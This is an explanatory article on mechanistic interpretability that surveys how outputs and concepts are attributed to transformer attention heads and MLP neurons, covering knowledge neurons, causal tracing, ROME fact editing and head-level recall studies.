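# Attributing Concepts to Attention Heads and Neurons in Transformer Models

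## The parts of a transformer and what it means to attribute an output to them

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all of today's large language models. Attribution methods score the internal parts of such a network by how much each contributes to an output, a behaviour or a concept. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a trained network's internal workings to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Attention heads and MLP neurons are the two kinds of part that matter most. Su, Kempe and Ullrich point out in *From Concepts to Components* (2025) that attribution research has concentrated on the neurons, and on fairly simple concepts such as the fact that Paris is in France.

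### One forward pass

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. This vector is the start of the *residual stream* at that token's position. The stream then passes through 12 layers in the small GPT-2 and 32 in the Llama model. In each layer, attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward layer, read the stream and add their own vectors to it.

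Much of the field's vocabulary for this comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. For a single position, in the notation of Su and colleagues, the stream after layer l is

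r_l = r_(l−1) + Σ_h a_(l,h) + m_l

Here r_(l−1) is the stream as layer l receives it, a_(l,h) is the output of head h in that layer, Σ_h runs over all the layer's heads, and m_l is the output of the MLP block. The token's starting vector is r_0. All of these vectors have the same length. The formula does not show that in most models the MLP block reads the stream after the heads of its layer have written to it. So m_l depends on every a_(l,h), and dependences like this cause much of the difficulty of attribution.

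After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2). It does this by rescaling the stream and taking its dot product with a fixed vector for each token, the token's *unembedding* vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP block, and one for the starting vector.

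### Neurons and heads

An MLP block works on one position at a time. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as

m = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

where x is the stream at that position, k_i is a fixed direction that the block compares with x, f is a simple nonlinear function, and v_i is a fixed output direction. Each term is one neuron. Its activation f(x · k_i) is a single number that changes with the text, while v_i stays the same whatever the text is. A neuron can therefore push harder or more softly, but always along the same line. The dot product of v_i with the unembedding vectors gives the tokens that the neuron promotes. For one GPT-2 neuron the top of that list includes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

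Some studies use the word "neuron" for a coordinate of the vector that the MLP block adds to the stream, and score those coordinates instead of the neurons in the block's hidden layer. In the small GPT-2, the vector has 768 coordinates and the hidden layer has 3,072 neurons. Scoring the coordinates is usually a mistake, because each one mixes all 3,072 neurons and nothing in the design makes a single coordinate meaningful. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The hidden layer allows no such rotation, because f acts on each hidden number separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that carry subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and the sets they found were about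 a hundred times smaller with hidden neurons than with output coordinates.

Attention heads do what MLP blocks cannot, which is to move information from one position to another. To produce its output at position i, a head multiplies the stream at each available position j by a matrix W_V, which gives a short *value vector*, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It averages the value vectors using a set of weights A_ij, the *attention pattern*, and a second matrix W_O expands the result to the full length of the stream:

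a_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

The weights come from a separate calculation. One matrix turns the current position into a *query* and another turns each available position into a *key*. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head the QK circuit and the other half, made of W_V and W_O, the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit determines what it writes from there. The two are separable because the rest of the head is a linear map once the attention pattern is fixed.

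A score for a head covers more than a score for a neuron. A neuron depends on one position and writes along one direction, whereas a head draws on all the preceding text and can write in any of dozens of directions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who present *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads, give similar reasons why heads are harder to visualise. One head they examined in Claude Haiku 3.5 does three unrelated jobs: it links the two pieces of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of a long word, and helps measure the width of a line of text. A high score on any one of these tasks would be correct but would still describe the head poorly.

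### An induction head at work

After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a good guess for the next word is "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that produces this guess. The first head, in an early layer, reads the previous token at every position, so the stream at "sat" then also carries the information that "cat" came before. The second, the *induction head*, is in a later layer. At the second "cat", its query encodes "cat" and its keys encode the token before each position, so the QK circuit finds the best match at "sat". The OV circuit then copies "sat" from that position and raises its logit.

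The rule works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated strings of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the attended token's logit. Their evidence that such heads drive learning from context in general is causal and strong for small models without MLP blocks, but mostly correlational for large models.

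Later work on a bigger model shows why it helps to analyze a head's QK and OV circuits separately. In a rhyming passage, one induction head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches an "ee" sound at the end of a line, whereas a simple induction head would match an exact token. Its OV circuit just copies the line break, as in the simple case. The head is more sophisticated than a simple induction head only in how it selects where to attend, and a single score for the whole head would not show that.

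The pair also makes attribution difficult. The first head's output at "sat" adds nothing directly to the logits at the end of the text, because it is at another position, but the induction head would have nothing to match without it.

### Attribution of what, and to what

The word "attribution" has other uses, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares. Feature attribution scores the pieces of the input, so in the example it would presumably give a high score to the earlier "cat sat". Component attribution scores parts of the network and would give high scores to the two heads. Data attribution scores the training examples that shaped the model. The three are easy to confuse because their techniques overlap heavily (remove something and measure the change, or use a gradient to estimate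 the change). Attention patterns add to the confusion because they look like scores for input words. They are only the weights one head uses to read from each position, and by the time a late head reads a position, the stream there holds information from many other words. Even the simple induction head attends to "sat" because of the word before it.

The output a component contributes to is easy to specify as a logit or a difference between two logits. A concept is harder to specify, and researchers mean at least three things by the word. Su and colleagues start from a set of examples that share a meaning or a characteristic. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) do the same in *NEAT*, where the concept of hate is 2,000 Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked as hateful.

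Most methods then turn the examples into a direction in the residual stream, the *concept vector*. A common recipe averages the stream over the examples and subtracts its average over a contrasting set:

v = (mean of r_l over examples with the concept) − (mean of r_l over examples without it)

Kavuri and colleagues skip the subtraction, so their vector also contains whatever is common to text in general. A concept vector can also be a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many rarely active parts. All of these methods rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states as the view that concepts form linear subspaces of the model's representations.

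The third meaning defines a concept by the model's behaviour and needs no vector. Arora and colleagues treat grammatical number this way. After "The parents", the logit of "are" should exceed the logit of "is", and they try to explain the size of the gap. Depending on which meaning they use, researchers can attribute the same concept to different components. A direction built from hateful comments may capture their subject matter or rudeness as well as the hate. A logit gap avoids this problem but only measures the model's preference between two verbs.

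### Three questions behind one score

In a tiny example model, two heads are followed by an MLP block. The correct token's logit is 4, and the starting vector adds nothing to it. The second row of the table gives the result of removing the first head and recomputing everything after it.

| | First head | Second head | MLP block | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| First head removed | 0 | −1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

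The first head's *direct contribution* is 2, the amount it adds to the logit itself. Its *causal effect* is 0.8, because the logit drops from 4 to 3.2 when the head is removed. Both figures are correct. They differ because the head's output is part of the MLP block's input, and the MLP block's contribution rises by 1.2 when the head is removed.

In a real model, researchers compute a component's direct contribution to a token's score by taking the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding vector. The final rescaling complicates this because it depends on the whole stream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the scale at its value in the intact run, so the contributions add up exactly. One run of the model gives the contributions of all components.

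Measuring a component's causal effect requires an intervention. In *ablation*, researchers replace the component's output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text, and let the later layers recompute. They can also keep a chosen set of components and ablate all the others. The share of the original behaviour that survives is the set's *faithfulness*. In *activation patching*, the replacement is the component's output on a second, chosen input. To study grammatical number, for example, researchers might run the model on "The parents" but give one head the output it has on "The parent". Because the two inputs differ only in number, any change in the model's output is due to that difference.

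The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. Setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state that no real text would produce. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these interventions on a single scale, with a component's own value at +1, its value on the contrasting input at −1, and the midpoint at 0. The positions of zero and average ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter doesn't choose them.

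Their paper also suggests another way to read the toy example. Suppose that the MLP block always adds 4.2 minus 0.6 times whatever the first head adds. The block then adds 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 in the intact model and 4.2 with the head removed, so the same rule covers both rows of the table and the block has not switched to a different mode. Such compensation, which McGrath and colleagues observed in a language model with 7 billion parameters, is usually called "self-repair", but under this rule the block does not detect or repair damage. The head's causal effect is its direct contribution of 2 minus the 1.2 by which it lowers the block's output, or 0.8. If the head is instead patched with a value from an input on which it adds −2, the MLP block adds 5.4, the logit is 2.4, and the causal effect of the same head doubles to 1.6.

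Removing a component can also have a large effect even when its direct contribution is small or zero. What the early head in the induction pair writes at the position of "sat" adds nothing directly to that word's logit, so a ranking by direct contribution would miss the head, even though removing it can stop the model from predicting "sat".

The name of a method does not always make clear which quantity it measures. Kavuri and colleagues switch neurons off one at a time, but their score is closer to a direct contribution than to a causal effect, because they send the layer's altered output straight to the unembedding and skip all the later layers. They also sum absolute changes in log-probability, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words can score as high as one that promotes them.

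Neither 2 nor 0.8 shows whether the first head *represents* the concept. To test that, researchers compare the head's output with a concept vector, or train a *probe*, a simple classifier meant to detect the concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates the difference in small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover three things from the activations: how deeply the brackets were nested, the distance between brackets in the nesting tree, and which open bracket was next in line to close. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the bracket next in line made performance collapse. The comparison is imperfect because one intervention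 removed directions and the other blocked an attention link, but the near-zero effect for depth and distance doesn't depend on that comparison.

Something similar seems to hold for heads in full-sized language models. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters encode *temporal horizon*, meaning whether a sentence concerns, for example, this afternoon or the next century. Their probes distinguished short horizons from long ones with a peak accuracy of about 99% in every model. But the heads that represented the horizon most strongly were almost entirely different from the ones that mattered causally, which Gupta and Shenk leave for future work to explain. Someone who tried to change how the model handles time by altering the heads that represented the horizon most strongly would mostly have picked the wrong ones.

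## Facts traced to MLP neurons, and why the field began there

After "The capital of France is", a language model should give "Paris" a high probability. The prompt doesn't contain that word, so the link between France and Paris must come from the model's weights. Two methods for locating such links in the weights shaped much of the later research. One scores individual neurons, and the other corrupts the prompt and then restores parts of the original computation one at a time. Both measure causal effects rather than what a component represents, and both pointed to the MLP blocks.

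### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a transformer that fills in a blank in a sentence. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden neurons each. For every neuron, at the position of the blank, they estimate how much its activation adds to the probability of the correct answer:

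Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is a fraction α of normal, and P′ is the gradient, which measures how fast that probability changes. The formula adds up the changes as the activation goes from zero to its normal value. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with an average over 20 steps.

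This method, *integrated gradients*, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced it for scoring the parts of an input. Using the gradient at the normal activation would be simpler, but that can miss a neuron completely. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) rises until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x would get a score of 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised f from 0 to 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in f. In a language model, the gradient can similarly miss a neuron that has already raised the probability of "Paris" close to 1, because a slightly higher activation would make almost no difference.

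For a single neuron, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero, which can be measured without gradients. Gradients save time because one backward pass gives them for all neurons at once. Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds to process a fact with nine prompts, so they presumably moved many neurons along the path together. The scores then add up to the joint effect of those neurons, but one neuron's share can differ from the effect of removing it alone. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁, which is smaller all along the path, and nothing to x₂, even though setting either number to zero would make the output zero.

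A neuron may score high on a prompt because of the prompt's grammar or a particular word in it. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues phrase each fact in several ways, with about nine templates per relation. For each prompt, they select the neurons that reach at least a fifth of the top score, then keep those selected for at least 70% of the prompts. They adjust this percentage until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. Their average of 4.13 is therefore mostly a product of the procedure and doesn't show how compactly BERT stores a fact. The overlap between facts is more informative, since two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, share 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations share 0.09.

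When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% on average, and when they doubled the neurons' activations, it rose by 31.17%. When they instead chose neurons by how active they were, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them also lowered it, by 1.27%. These changes are relative, so a 29% drop takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. The correct answer therefore keeps much of its probability without the fact's neurons.

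This test is not very independent of the method, since the score already estimates the effect of zeroing. Better evidence comes from texts that Dai and colleagues collected with a search engine. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. Among the texts with both "Ireland" and "Dublin", the ones that activated the neurons most stated that Dublin is the capital, while the least activating ones mentioned the city in some other connection. This suggests that the neurons don't simply respond whenever BERT is about to predict "Dublin". Dai and colleagues show this pattern for three facts.

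### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that predicts the next word. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that compares three runs of the model. With the France prompt, it would go as follows:

- In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of France is" normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
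- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vector of "France", and the probability of "Paris" falls.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but patch one saved activation back in. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that activation carried information that the model needs for the answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that, for a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found an average loss of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 of 48 at the last token of the subject (the last piece of "Needle" in "The Space Needle") recovered 8.7 points on average. The stream also had a strong effect at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, as expected, because the model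 reads its answer from there.

Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of the MLP blocks or only those of the attention layers. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. They also restored the stream in an early layer while holding the later MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs, and the restoration lost its effect. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs did not have a similar effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLP blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject once the model has read the subject's full name, and that attention in the high layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

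The method locates a range of layers rather than a single layer. Hase and colleagues explain that researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, and they use ten in one illustration and five in their main experiments. The method also doesn't identify individual neurons, because it treats each MLP block as a unit.

Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons in the top layers of BERT, so the two results seem to conflict. However, the studies used different models and examined different token positions. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, so they could not have found neurons that act at "France". Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe a mechanism that would account for both findings, in which some neurons in deep layers raise the answer's probability directly,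 while others in shallow and middle layers help to activate them, partly through attention.

Yu and Ananiadou find the direct contributors by comparing the log-probability of the answer with and without a neuron's output added to the stream at its layer, skipping the later layers. This takes a single run of the model. To check the choice causally, they zeroed the top ten neurons for each sentence in Llama-7B, which has 352,256 hidden MLP neurons. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. Choosing neurons by the size of their activation failed here too, as zeroing those neurons raised the probability slightly, to 22.9%. So a few neurons can matter a good deal for a fact in a larger model as well, if the researcher chooses them separately for each sentence.

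### Rewriting a fact

If a middle MLP block really stores the link between France and Paris, it should be possible to replace that link by changing the block's weights. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or *ROME*, to test this. They treat the block's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a *key* k into a *value* v by multiplication. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones inside attention heads.)

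To make the model answer "Rome", they would first run it on many short texts that end in "France" and average the activations of the block's hidden neurons at that token. The average is the key. They would then search for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome" when it replaces the block's normal output at "France". The search also penalizes vectors that change how the model continues "France is a", so that the country doesn't turn into something else. This vector is the new value, and the edited matrix is

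W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys commonly occur together in Wikipedia text, and using it minimizes the edit's effect on other stored associations. The key covers the whole hidden layer, so ROME doesn't rely on single neurons. Meng and colleagues contrast this with the view that each neuron is a separate memory.

They tested the edits on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. Each statement comes with rephrased prompts, and with similar subjects that the edit should not affect. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and the third shows the percentage in which it keeps the old answer for similar subjects. The overall score is the harmonic mean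 of the three.

| | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Editing through knowledge neurons barely improved on making no edit. Dai and colleagues had done better in BERT. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output directions and added eight times the new answer's embedding. This made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. They had presented this as a proof of concept, but the gap between 35.6 and 89.2 suggests that editing a few high-scoring neurons is a poor way to change a fact, even when zeroing them has a measurable effect.

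### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

ROME's success seemed to strongly support causal tracing because, on average, edits generalized best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Hase and colleagues asked whether this also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing locates one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing each fact in its own layer should work better.

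They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine layers. Many facts showed their largest tracing effects outside the layers researchers normally edit, but edits in the normal range still worked for them. At layer 6, the default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

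ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left very little variation for tracing to explain, which could account for the null result. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit imitated tracing by making the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject.

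Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, which is also a good place to edit. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where best to change it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

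This weakens a common form of evidence. Researchers often alter a component, see the expected change in behaviour, and take that as proof of the location. The change proves that the component can affect the behaviour, but altering another component might have worked equally well. Dai and colleagues' tests on random neurons and on highly active ones don't rule this out.

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Chen and colleagues from the same year that editing guided by tracing can rival fine-tuning. This is encouraging for editing, but it would answer Hase and colleagues' objection only if edits at other locations did worse. Yan and colleagues address another weakness of tracing studies, most of which alter one component at a time. When they altered two heads or two MLP layers of the small GPT-2 together, the joint effect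 could differ clearly from the sum of the separate effects. A component that looks unimportant alone may therefore matter in combination.

Testing every combination is impossible, so they let the strength of each intervention vary between 0 and 1, use gradients to find a good set, and gradually force each strength to 0 or 1. In a gender bias test on GPT-2 medium, this was 229 times faster than adding components one by one and almost as effective. They count 4,608 MLP neurons in DistilGPT2, or 768 in each of its six layers, so their single-neuron results concern coordinates of the blocks' output, not hidden neurons.

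### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether the neurons store facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, using sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method traced the choice of determiner to two neurons, one for "this" and "that" and one for "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every combination of a plural determiner and a noun. Both neurons were in the top layers, like the neurons for facts, and the method singled them out about as sharply as it did those neurons.

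Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", none of which Niu and colleagues had used to find it, so its effect is not limited to two specific words. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to appear together, and this only partly matches the grammatical rule.

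The same could be true of neurons for facts. The paraphrase filter would not remove a neuron that promotes "Paris" whenever "France" is nearby, because all the paraphrases of a fact contain the same subject and have the same answer. Dai and colleagues' examples with Dublin are evidence against this for a few facts, since those neurons were much less active on sentences that mentioned both the city and the country without saying that the city is the capital.

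Niu and colleagues' second objection is that the neurons have too little influence. Zeroing them changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong determiner in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests of knowledge-neuron edits on two datasets, with success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%. These results show that the model doesn't depend on the neurons alone, but they don't show whether the neurons store a fact or a word pattern, because a fact stored in several places would be just as hard to change.

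ROME changes the model's answer much more reliably, so Niu and colleagues tested whether related answers change too. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it name a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, it still named a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests, edits also carried over to reversed statements and synonyms much less often than they succeeded on the original prompt. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

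Meng and colleagues had already written that the associations ROME edits run in one direction and that changing both directions would take two edits. If a model stores "Canada, capital, Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa, capital of, Canada", an edit to one should leave the other intact, and both could still be in the MLP blocks. An edit's failure to change the reverse association is therefore weak evidence about where facts are stored, but much better evidence against describing the edit as a change in what the model knows about Canada. Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "knowledge", but it matters in practice to anyone who wants to correct or delete a fact regardless of how it is asked for.

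*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) examines how specific such neurons are in a model that handles images as well as text. An earlier method chose neurons whose removal did the least damage to other knowledge but also suppressed the target knowledge less. Low damage elsewhere can simply mean that the neurons have little effect. Comparing activations was crucial for finding neurons strongly tied to a particular piece of knowledge.

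### Why neurons and facts became the default

The theory behind the focus on neurons came from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that each MLP neuron works like an entry in a memory. The entry's key is a pattern in the text, and its value is the likely next words. For each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer language model, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every neuron's texts. Some patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes", and others were about meaning, such as describing television shows. Superficial patterns dominated in the lower layers.

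The evidence for the values was thinner. In the upper layers, the word a neuron promoted most matched the next word of its most activating text in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still rare, and in the lower ten layers the rate was close to zero. A typical text also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. So even the study behind the memory view found that most predictions combine many neurons, which is hard to reconcile with looking up a fact in a few of them. The more modest claim that people can interpret single neurons has held up better. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports it.

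Su and colleagues name the memory view as a main reason neurons are prominent in attribution research. MLP blocks also hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, as Geva and colleagues point out, so they are an obvious place to look for a large store of facts. Neurons are also convenient to study, because a researcher only has to zero or double a single number or take its gradient.

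Facts are also convenient to study. Dai and colleagues say they chose them "for ease of evaluation" and kept to one-word answers for simplicity. Existing templates gave them 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts, and they measured success with a single probability. No comparable set of prompts or measure exists for concepts like reasoning or safety, which have no one-word answer.

Tracing facts to neurons also had a potential application, since model owners might want to correct outdated information or remove private data. Dai and colleagues tried removing information by zeroing the output directions of the 20 neurons most common among facts about people's places of birth. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the facts, roughly doubled on birthplaces and rose by only 1.1% on other facts. But its perplexity on birthplaces was already 1,450 before the edit, so BERT had predicted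 them poorly to begin with.

Attention had meanwhile acquired a mixed reputation. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not an explanation. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they used a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, and found that attention weights often differed from gradients in which words they marked as important. They also searched for and found very different attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search treated the weights as independent of the rest of the network. A trained model computes its attention weights from its parameters, so it might never produce the alternative weights. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation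 depends on what one means by the term. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), later work has argued that the answer also depends heavily on the task.

This dispute is a weak reason to ignore heads, because it was about whether attention weights show which input words matter. A head can matter a great deal even if its attention pattern is misleading. The dispute doesn't seem to have deterred Dai and colleagues, who describe attention scores as a strong baseline for attribution.

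Pruning results may have made attention heads look dispensable. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large share of the heads from trained models without much loss of performance. But overall performance can hold up even if a removed head was doing something useful, because other heads do the same job, later components compensate for its loss, or the test contains few cases that need it. The results also don't show that the remaining heads are unimportant, and Michel and colleagues found that some parts of a model rely on having many heads more than others do.

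### Did researchers neglect the heads?

Su and colleagues' complaint that attribution research tends to overlook attention has some support. In a review of work on localization, Hase and colleagues say that neurons are the most common focus, although their count includes image models and recurrent networks, which have no transformer heads. A few years earlier, researchers made the opposite complaint. Geva and colleagues wrote in 2020 that much of the literature dealt with attention and that the role of MLP blocks remained underexplored, and Dai and colleagues said much the same in 2021. Yu and Ananiadou observe that most studies of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, concentrate on heads.

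In *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey this research and describe close to forty named kinds of head. These include heads that find repeated words, move names to the end of the prompt, match answers to option letters or count upwards. The number of named kinds shows that researchers have not neglected attention heads, but the survey leaves out MLP blocks by design, so it can't show which kind of component they have studied more overall.

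It also shows that few kinds of known heads are involved in recalling knowledge. Zheng and colleagues sort the heads into four stages: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing the answer. Most known heads belong to the two middle stages. Their table for knowledge recall lists only four kinds, and three of those concern how models handle multiple-choice or yes-no questions. Only the "memory head" retrieves facts about the subject of a prompt. The claim that heads have been neglected is therefore fair for research on stored knowledge, but not for research on circuits.

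Research on stored knowledge also considered attention. Meng and colleagues found that at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce "Paris", attention mattered more than the MLP blocks. They also tried editing the attention weights in late layers, but the edited model tended to repeat the new answer instead of generalizing from it. ROME changes only MLP weights.

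## The same facts followed through the attention heads

The MLP account of recall doesn't explain how information moves between tokens. Whatever an MLP block adds to the residual stream at "France" stays at that position until an attention head carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model has to predict "Paris". Causal tracing had shown that attention matters there, but not what the heads read or write.

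### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. A typical CounterFact prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", and the correct completion is "Apple".

They first blocked attention between chosen positions. To block attention from "by" to "Music", they set the attention score between the query at "by" and the key at "Music" to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. They did this for every head in several adjacent layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. If the probability of "Apple" falls, information the model needs was passing from "Music" to "by" in those layers.

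Blocking the last position from attending to the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), cut the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. The method can miss information that reached the last position before the blocked layers, which is one reason to block several layers at once.

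Next, Geva and colleagues examined the stream at the last token of the subject. They converted it into scores for vocabulary tokens, as if it were the final layer's output, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, whereas the average of the subject's starting vectors gave 4.1% in GPT-2 XL. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP blocks at this position lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

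This supports Meng and colleagues' view that MLP blocks add facts at the subject, although much of this happens in earlier layers than the ones they had located. In these models, each position has access only to what comes before it, so the MLP blocks processing "Music" can't use the words "is owned by" to select the relevant fact. They can add the company's owner, products and founders to the stream, but a later step must select the owner.

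In most cases an attention layer supplies the answer at the last position. Geva and colleagues took the output of each attention layer at that position and checked whether the token it promoted most was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the prompts, and of at least one MLP block for 31.3%. When they blocked the last position from reading the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, but first in the attention layer's output, so the heads don't simply copy the most prominent word.

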